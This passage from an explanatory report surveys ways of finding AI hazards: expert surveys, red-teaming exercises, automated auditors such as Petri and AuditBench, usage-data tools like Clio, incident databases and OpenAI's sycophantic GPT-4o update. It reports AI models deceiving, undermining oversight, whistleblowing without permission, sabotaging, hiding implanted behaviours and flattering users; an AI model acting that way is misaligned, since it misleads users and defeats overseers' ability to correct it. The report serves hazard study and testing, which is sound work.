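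A loss of $100 billion is also not that unusual when ordinary harm is added up over five years. One expert argued that scams already cost Australia about $10 billion a year, and counted worldwide losses above $20 billion a year as catastrophic because they would reach $100 billion in five years. On this reading, millions of small frauds could add up to a catastrophe. Most experts can't have read the scale this way, or the averages would be much higher, but those who did pushed the averages up.

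Another expert asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that AI adds. Suppose a hospital's biased AI tool delays kidney transplants for some patients, but the hospital would otherwise have used an equally biased formula. The first method counts every resulting death and the second counts none.

The scale suits some risks much better than others. *Overreliance and unsafe use*, which includes a teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th by severity. This may be partly because all the experts chose top concerns, while only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. The ten areas of harm also leave out psychological harm. An expert could count suicides as physical harm, but had no obvious place to count lost sleep or lost friends. The low severity rank is therefore only weak evidence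 that dependence is a minor risk.

AI welfare fitted even worse, because none of the ten areas concerned harm to AI systems. Experts were instructed to use the human rights column and adjust it. Some rated the suffering of AI systems, while others considered the damage people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems are conscious. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against taking its low rating to mean that it is unimportant.

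### Who was on the panel

Saeri and colleagues could track responses to 826 invitations, of which 163 led to a completed survey. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to spend hours on a survey about its risks. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa.

The panel also overlapped with the people who write lists of AI risks. Many of the study's co-authors were panellists, and the co-authors include Gipiškis, Golpayegani and Ziosi, who have all written risk frameworks or reviews of the field. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the panel may therefore overlook the same risks that the published lists omit.

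Other surveys show how much the answers depend on who is asked and what they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports estimates from its panel of experts and from four AI models.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
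| AI risk specialists in the Delphi study | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by September 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Nearly the same question | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
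| Four AI models | Same | Median 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |

The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times the 0.3%, but the two estimates are compatible because they use different thresholds. Losses of $100 billion are enough to meet the Delphi study's threshold, whereas killing 10% of humanity would mean over 800 million deaths. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the groups surveyed. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

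A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking about separate, observable outcomes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has separate questions on mass death, financial loss from cybercrime, and a slide into authoritarianism in a large economy. Readers can then decide how to weigh financial losses against deaths.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

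Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for addressing it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts mostly gave AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI affects without their using it) 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Affected stakeholders mostly got 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, mostly got 4 or 5 for responsibility.

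Such a gap is normal in aviation or medicine, where passengers and patients rely on others to keep them safe. Saeri and colleagues argue that it is more worrying in AI because the kinds of laws and liability rules that protect passengers are new or missing there. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the cost itself, while most of the benefits go to other people.

The ratings are less useful for assigning specific duties. "Responsible" combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so a rating of 5 doesn't show which of these the expert had in mind. A company that builds a companion chatbot on another firm's model would count as a deployer in the survey. One expert argued that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy because they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it. The same argument would apply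 to the chatbot's memory and personality, which the developer of the underlying model may never see.

Experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 industries. One expert rated property's vulnerability much higher than the others did, pointing out that fraudsters have already sold houses they didn't own. An estate agent could learn more from that comment than from the median rating.

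### Adding risks to the list

The panel rated a list of 24 risks that Slattery and colleagues had already compiled, and could not add to it. Even when asked about their top concerns, panelists had to choose from the list. The study therefore ranks risks rather than identifying them.

However, some of the experts' written comments describe hazards more specific than any of the 24 definitions. One expert warned that a foreign state could use an affectionate chatbot to make a company's employees fall in love with it and reveal secrets. Another mentioned open-source software projects struggling with false bug reports written by AI, a problem similar to the flood of AI-generated stories that led some magazines to close submissions.

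Some of the experts' suggestions overlap with existing categories, so somebody has to check each one against the list. For example, one expert wanted a separate category for people such as loan applicants, who suffer from a bank's biased AI without using it themselves, but the survey's "affected stakeholders" seem to include them already.

A Delphi study can be designed to collect such suggestions through *open elicitation*, in which experts describe risks in their own words. The companion chatbot company could do it like this:

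1. Before showing its risk register to anyone, the company asks school nurses, psychiatrists and engineers how the chatbot could harm a teenager. A nurse writes that pupils with eating disorders use it to rehearse what to tell their doctors.
2. A facilitator merges duplicates and compares the answers with the register. The nurse's example is neither a mishandled crisis nor dependence, so it becomes a new entry.
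3. The whole panel rates the old and new entries together and again says what is missing. A psychiatrist adds that some patients rehearse with the chatbot to hide self-harm as well.

The order matters because people who see a list first tend to think within its categories. The nurse's suggestion also deserves an entry, even if nobody else has seen the problem. A rule that keeps only the risks most experts agree on would remove knowledge that only one person has.

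Asking experts to suggest new risks takes more work than giving them a fixed list. Saeri and colleagues already asked their panel to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, along with vulnerability and responsibility, and worried about overburdening it. A separate, shorter survey would probably be a better way to look for new risks. Uuk and colleagues did something similar for safeguards, refining an initial list of 37 at a workshop before the main survey.

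### Severe risks that few lists mention

The risks that experts rate as most serious don't seem to be the ones that published lists mention most often. Experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest estimated chance of catastrophic harm, but only 25% of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version of the MIT repository mention them. Competitive dynamics appear in 21%. The two risks mentioned most often, unfair discrimination (63%) and loss of privacy (59%), are not among the five that the experts considered most severe.

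False information is less clearly neglected. It appears in 37% of the documents, about average for the 24 subdomains, but the whole misinformation domain makes up just 4% of individual entries. Weapons and cyberattacks are both severe and frequently covered, appearing in 57% of the documents.

The mismatch doesn't prove the lists are wrong, because the people who compiled them may care about harms that are already happening, whereas the Delphi scale gives most weight to very large ones. But a company that uses the number of mentions to decide what to examine first would probably neglect competitive pressure, including the pressure on its own staff to release a product before it is safe.

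### Language models as panellists

Because human panels are slow and expensive, researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In a February 2026 test, Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Another instance of the model acted as the facilitator, and the panel went through the usual rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first checked the simulated experts against known answers. The experts predicted how often an AI agent succeeded at hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now superseded, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became much worse, so the models were relying on knowledge and not just on patterns in the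 numbers. The test used only one round, so it provides little evidence on whether discussion between simulated experts improves their answers.

Lorenz and Fritz then used AI models to repeat three studies that had used human panels. In one, experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while the two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6. The models did worse on distant or open-ended questions. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming, their median estimate was about half the human median.

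In a study of ransomware by Lorenz and Fritz, most of the simulated experts misunderstood a question about the size of ransom payments and multiplied the average payment by the chance that a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz found the error in the written reasoning, reworded the question and asked it again, which would be much harder with a human panel that had disbanded.

Agreement among the simulated experts is poor evidence that they are right. In the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model were only 0.5 points apart after discussion, while different models playing the same role were still 4.4 points apart. Five roles played by one model are therefore not equivalent to five independent experts. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) found a similar problem after giving AI agents the initial answers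 of people in 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Depending on the type of model, the agents reached full consensus about 34 or 44 percentage points more often than the people did, and their consensus did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

Using several different models helps somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard combines four models, whose estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. But these models may have been trained on much of the same text. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) points out that a model's prior knowledge is largely opaque, so organisers can't select models for their different backgrounds as they could select a nurse and an engineer.

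The tests also covered only estimation. Lorenz and Fritz supplied every quantity in advance, so their results can't show whether simulated experts would find a hazard that nobody had listed. After every new release, the chatbot company could use such a panel to update its estimate of failed attempts to quit, but it would still need the nurse in order to learn that pupils were rehearsing for their doctors.

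## Open-ended red teaming as a way to find new hazards

The nurse could describe her pupils' rehearsals because she had already seen them. To find a hazard that nobody has seen, someone usually has to use the system and try to provoke harmful behavior. Red teaming does this, but much of it only checks for hazards already on a list.

In *directed* red teaming, testers look for hazards that are already listed. The company with the companion chatbot might ask 20 people to write about self-harm in different ways and count how often the crisis message fails to appear. In *open-ended* red teaming, testers look for anything harmful. The company might ask the same 20 people to use the chatbot for an evening as a 15-year-old would, and to describe whatever worries them. One tester might notice an unlisted hazard, such as the chatbot criticising her real friends whenever she mentions them.

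*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, describes a similar split between "consentive" threat models, where the risks are well defined, and "dissentive" ones, where they are unclear. Many exercises fall in between. For example, testers may have to look for bias but decide for themselves what counts.

### Who tests, and what they are told

An open-ended exercise can find only what its testers think of trying and recognise as harmful, so it needs testers with varied backgrounds and instructions that leave them room to explore. The analysts also have to build categories from the testers' reports. If they sort everything under existing headings, a report of a new hazard may end up under "toxic content", where nobody will notice that it is new.

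In an early large exercise of this kind, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". The researchers suggested a few topics but deliberately did not define "harmful". The crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks, or attempts to get a harmful response. Software then placed similar conversations close together on a map, and the researchers labelled the clusters by hand.

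Most clusters were familiar, such as attempts to get discriminatory or offensive answers. The surprises included small clusters about animal abuse and subtle forms of misinformation. Reviewers also labelled 1,000 of the conversations using 20 tags. They often chose "Other", which suggests that the fixed tags didn't cover everything.

These clusters, and the gaps in what they cover, reflect what the testers thought to try. The models had learned from some computer code, but nobody tried to make them write harmful programs. Ganguli and colleagues thought that experts, or a hint in the instructions, might have prompted such attacks, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none reported being under 25 and only two were 65 or older.

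In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much instructions matter in red teaming. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from looking for "any harm" to looking for a single named risk. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and recorded how often it got a harmful response from five models.

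| Kind of harm | Broad instructions | Medium | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Broad instructions worked best for two of the three kinds of harm. However, the experiment counted successes rather than new kinds of harm, so an attacker that found the same problem 100 times would score well. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of instructions changes the results, but it doesn't show that broad instructions uncover more unlisted hazards. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red teaming exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions never covered.

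### How caste bias became a category

Other people can use a tester's discovery much more easily once it has a name and a test. Caste bias went most of the way there in an exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public testing of AI. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, tested four models. The path from a finding to a named hazard has five steps:

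1. **Report.** Someone describes the behaviour and gives evidence. At a workshop before the exercise, Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, such as the idea that members of one caste are more intelligent. During the exercise, testers flagged biased responses and gave a reason for each.
2. **Reproduction.** Other people check that the behaviour happens again and is not an accident of wording. Trained annotators accepted or rejected each flagged response, but acceptance didn't show that the model would repeat it. Some testers had made a model choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects that it may simply have picked the first one. Swapping the order would help to settle this.
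3. **Clustering.** Analysts group similar reports. IMDA used software to find themes in the English responses, but only within five preset categories, so the software could not propose a sixth.
4. **New category.** Analysts name and define a group that has no place in the existing scheme. The organisers had started from a US-oriented bias benchmark with nine categories, none of which was caste. The Indian participants ranked caste as their greatest concern, and the organisers put it into an open category for "unique challenges".
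5. **Standing test.** Developers repeat a fixed test on each new model. IMDA plans to turn the exercise's data into benchmarks.

Participants named caste bias at the workshop, before the exercise began. The Indian participants already knew about it, but it was an unknown known for any developer whose tests followed the American categories. Probing the models then produced examples. Annotators accepted 127 of the 198 responses that testers had flagged as unique challenges, a category that also covered Vietnamese bias against young people. Asking the right people what to look for probably contributed more to the discovery of caste bias than probing the models did.

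A benchmark also has a narrower purpose than the red teaming that led to it. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) includes "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among Microsoft's eight lessons. A caste benchmark could show whether models improve, but it wouldn't find a bias that nobody has listed yet.

### What public exercises found

Most of the large public exercises have been more directed than their publicity suggests.

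| Exercise | Participants | Task | New kinds of hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | Make an AI assistant behave badly | A few unexpected clusters, mostly known harms |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | Preset challenges on 21 topics | No, more instances of known ones |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | Show that a model contradicts its documentation | Mostly known ones, some in places the developers had missed |
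| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 enrolled | Make three applications fail in preset ways | The published account covers design, not findings |
| Singapore, 2024 | 54 in person, 308 online | Find cultural bias in everyday use | Yes, relative to the US benchmark, mainly from workshops |
| Singapore, 2026 | More than 80 | Extract protected data from simulated apps | No, more instances of a known one |

Mislove's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), a White House post, promoted that year's red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. But the organisers had fixed the tasks in advance. KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. The event produced more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the organisers'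 report, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. In ITPro Today's summary of the findings, chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but very easy to lead into inaccuracies. These findings are useful, but DeepMind's taxonomy had included misinformation since 2021.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more open exercise, held in 2024, in which participants wrote 200 reports about OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each report had to show a significant, well-evidenced conflict with the model's documentation. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports only gave another example of a known kind of failure.

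One participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to allow legal advice. The participant showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes with invented content, and the developers changed the documentation to rule this use out. The hazard was already known, because lawyers had submitted AI-invented cases to courts, but the documentation shown to participants didn't mention it. Most of the other participants were trying to get past the model's safeguards, as one would expect at a hacker conference. One case is not much evidence, but it suggests why testers with varied backgrounds help.

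While processing reports, the reviewers themselves also found that the event's organisers had connected the model's safety filter more permissively than the reviewers expected. The testers could not see this setting, so they could report only its effects.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that public exercises supply testers who know the norms of the places where people will use a system. In the NIST pilot, any adult living in the United States could enrol, but the tasks were narrow, such as making a meal planner give harmful advice or a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise on six listed categories of risk. High scorers are good at producing listed failures, but they may not be especially good at noticing new ones. The second exercise had one open element, since the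 testers also had to judge how useful the categories were.

Singapore's second exercise covered one hazard, data leakage. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract data from an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This continues a pattern from 2024, when annotators accepted 67% of flagged responses in regional languages and 49% of those in English.

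A *bias bounty* pays people to find unfair behaviour in an AI system. Humane Intelligence's *Insights* page lists one on accessibility that ran from 6 October to 7 November 2025. The listing includes no findings, so it is not evidence that bounties uncover new kinds of hazard.

### AI systems as testers

Developers also use AI agents to explore how other models behave. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to investigate, and an AI auditor turns it into a simulated situation and holds a long conversation with the model being tested. An AI judge then scores the transcripts and passes the most concerning ones to people.

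In a trial with 111 instructions and 14 models, *Petri* found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with misuse, and whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing. The first three were familiar concerns. Whistleblowing better shows what people still have to judge. An AI judge can find transcripts where it happens, but people must decide whether the model was right about the wrongdoing, whether it should have acted without permission, and whether the behaviour is a hazard at all.

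Petri is only partly open-ended, because people write the instructions and the judge scores a fixed list of qualities. A human may never see an odd behaviour that scores low on all of them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to notice they are being tested. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

To measure how well automated auditors search, researchers need models whose problems they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. With several sets of tools, an auditing agent correctly identified the behaviour only about 31% to 35% of the time. Newer agents may well do better. But researchers had thought of all these behaviours, so even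 a perfect score would not show that an agent can recognise a hazard that nobody has imagined.

People and agents may do better together, at least on easier cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test included only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their actions.

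The results of an automated audit can also depend on the background material people give the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found this by giving Petri auditors different material before they tested coding agents for three behaviours, including sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure). Two companies could therefore use the same tool on the same model and reach different conclusions.

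### Easy hits, secrecy and slow harms

Critics complain that "red teaming" can mean almost anything. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes a US executive order that defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws", which is broad enough to cover both an afternoon of testing by ten employees and a national competition. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found somewhat more clarity than a year earlier, but continuing questions about how to do it and what it can achieve. Some vagueness is necessary if testers are to look for the unexpected, but it does not excuse a company that says only that it red teamed a product. The company could still publish who the testers were, how long they had and what instructions they received, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends.

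Paying red teamers tends to reward attacks that are easy to produce. Ganguli's team paid crowdworkers per set of conversations, and some reused one template with different words. After reviewers at DEF CON in 2024 introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples, participants began to mass-produce attacks on the safeguards. By the end of the first day, such attacks qualified only for the $500 prizes, which required evidence of a general failure.

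However, the small prizes kept one security engineer going after early frustration, and he went on to produce systematic evidence. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid out. Singapore's organisers gave bonus points for variety and for covering several categories. Rules that reward variety seem worth having, partly because repeated reports distort estimates of how many hazards remain unfound.

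Secrecy is a more serious problem for identifying new hazards, because a finding that stays inside one company can't become a shared category. Ganguli and colleagues released their own data, but they point out that most organisations have strong reasons not to publish embarrassing results. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Recipients don't share reports with other affected companies by default, so a tester who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a form for each. The forms also use incompatible categories and have between seven and 53 fields.

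Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report can help an attacker, but a developer can usually name a hazard without publishing the prompts that revealed it. Longpre and colleagues built a common form for sending one report to several recipients. This should reduce duplication, but companies still have to agree to publish what they learn.

Testers may also suffer from what they read. Ganguli and colleagues warned participants, let them choose topics they could tolerate and gave reviewers previews of disturbing conversations. In surveys, people mostly reported enjoying the work and feeling few negative emotions. But the reviewers' survey was optional, so people who found the work upsetting may have left without answering. Letting testers avoid painful subjects is right, but it can leave gaps, which may be why self-harm and child abuse were among the less common tags. Automation moves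 some of the exposure to the people who check the results. Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

The hardest criticism of red teaming to answer is that it misses harms that only appear over time or across many users. Most conversations in the 2022 exercise lasted one to four turns. Singapore's organisers asked testers to use no more than three prompts per attempt and gave the most points for using only one, because they wanted data for a benchmark. No tester could become dependent on a chatbot under those rules, and a few hundred testers working alone could not reveal what happens when millions of people rely on the same model.

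*Reality Check* (2025) takes a more favourable view, arguing that red teaming is especially valuable in fields such as education and healthcare, where harms may emerge gradually. It suggests repeated rounds to check whether updates have introduced new problems. Repeated rounds would catch a chatbot that becomes more manipulative after an update, but they would miss dependence that builds slowly, unless the same testers kept using the chatbot between rounds. A company that paid them to do so would be deliberately exposing them to the harm it was looking for. Much of the evidence on dependence will therefore have to come from people who already use the product.

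## Finding harms in usage data, incident reports and complaints

Some harms appear only after release, because they are rare, develop slowly or come from uses that testers didn't expect. Safeguards can also weaken during use. After the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). Raine had signed up for help with schoolwork, so a test of that use would have looked at homework. Other harms arise only from the combined activity of many users, as when a thousand accounts each request a little harmless text and together flood the web with spam.

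Companies can look for such harms in their usage data. Outsiders mostly have to rely on incident databases and complaints.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Company staff can't read millions of conversations, and many users would object if they tried. Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, gives analysts summaries instead. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

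1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Analysts browse the groups on a map or in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones.

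Clio is useful for finding unanticipated hazards because analysts don't have to name a hazard beforehand. In one case, it grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated, found a coordinated network and removed the accounts. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing filters, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. It is much less useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

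In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio reconstructed the broad topics with 94% accuracy. Harm is harder to judge than topic, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) notes that the original tests did not cover questions about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings. It also warns that the summaries tend to assume the worst. A summary can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against using Clio's groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is. Fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", are better for that.

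### Rates of distress and lost autonomy

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used fixed categories to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on how far it could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT.

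| Product | What the company measured | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Claude | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Claude | Signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending an AI-written message | 0.018% | Conversations |
| Claude | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | Conversations |
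| ChatGPT | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users |
| ChatGPT | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users |
| ChatGPT | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | Weekly users |

The Claude and ChatGPT rates aren't comparable, because someone who has 50 conversations in a week can count 50 times in the Claude figures but only once in the ChatGPT figures. Rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

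Sharma and colleagues think their rates for distorted beliefs and regretted actions are probably too low. People who regret sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and most of the users who adopted a distorted belief still seemed to hold it. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. However, some errors could push the rates up. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, many "moderate" conversations could still be counted as "severe".

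OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are a particular problem for rare conditions. In an invented example, 700 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and a classifier correctly flags 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it adds 999 false alarms. Most of the 1,629 people it flags are then not in crisis, and the uncorrected count is more than double the true number.

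Usage data also provide little evidence about causes. OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but people who were already lonely may also have used the chatbot more.

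Dependence on AI is especially hard to find in usage data. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could detect a user who wrote "I can't get through my day without you", but not a teenager whose use grew over six months from ten minutes an evening to four hours.

### What gets into an incident database

Three public collections record harms from AI. In the AI Incident Database, people submit reports, and volunteer editors review them and group news stories about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news automatically. It also covers "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident, whereas incident databases usually focus on harm. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also includes disputes and automated systems that don't use AI.

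Suppose a school announces that it will install cameras to detect pupils' emotions, but parents stop the plan before the cameras are used. AIAAIC could count this as a controversy and the OECD might count it as a hazard, but the AI Incident Database would have no harmful event to record. Differences between the three totals therefore partly reflect different definitions.

Editors' interests affect the totals too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around the country's election and searched local news for earlier cases. The search preserved incidents that the international press had largely ignored, but Kosovo's share of the new entries does not mean that a tenth of the world's AI incidents happen in a country of under two million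 people. The date an incident was added can also mislead, since one of the new entries is a wrongful arrest from 2021.

Only 11 of the 148 incidents are in the group on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other interpersonal risks. By contrast, if 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.2 million people in a single week. Most of them were presumably in distress for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so this figure is not a count of unreported incidents. But if ChatGPT handled even one in 1,000 of these cases badly, there would be 1,200 badly handled cases a week, far more than journalists could investigate.

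A rate of harm needs the number of people or hours exposed to AI as its denominator. Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news, to correct for press attention, doesn't produce such a rate. The OECD finds that incidents have received more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about product launches.

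### Automated coding of 13 harms

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker makes the AI Incident Database easier to search. A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates the incident's severity separately for each of the 13 types of harm in the initiative's taxonomy. The death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user could therefore count as both physical and psychological harm, although Jiao and colleagues' coding allowed only one.

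The results are easy to misread because totals across the 13 types count some incidents several times, and the lowest rating, "negligible", includes cases where the reports mention no harm of that type. If a journalist never asked whether a fraud victim became depressed, the tracker would record negligible psychological harm.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of the coding. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, then agreed on a final answer for each. Several language models matched these answers on severity at least as well as the two people had matched each other, but this is a low standard because the two people's agreement was only fair (kappa of 0.31). The pilot covered ten types of harm and apparently did not include the three added later, one of which is psychological harm.

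In MIT's timeline of coded incidents, the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Some of this rise is probably real, since tools for imitating voices and faces have improved a great deal. But deepfake scams are also easy to report as news, because they involve a video, a victim and a sum of money. Diffuse harms lack these details, and the tracker leaves them out.

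Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence on journalists. However, TIME notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of only the most serious incidents, so these laws will reveal little about common but milder harms.

### Complaints and the GPT-4o update

Users often notice a problem before journalists do. In March 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread the problem was.

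A month later OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulses. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

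The company had checked the update in several ways:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on malicious users, along with topics such as suicide and health |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the new version and, according to employees, were more likely to return daily |
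| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and completed the release on Friday 25 April.

Complaints began immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

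The company then committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the metrics look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

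Complaints worked well here because the change was sudden and many users found it ridiculous. They worked much less well for the version that OpenAI restored. The company described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it came from late March and that Altman had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. It remained available through the spring and summer, when some people talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often such crises happen or how many the chatbot caused, but they were ample reason to investigate.

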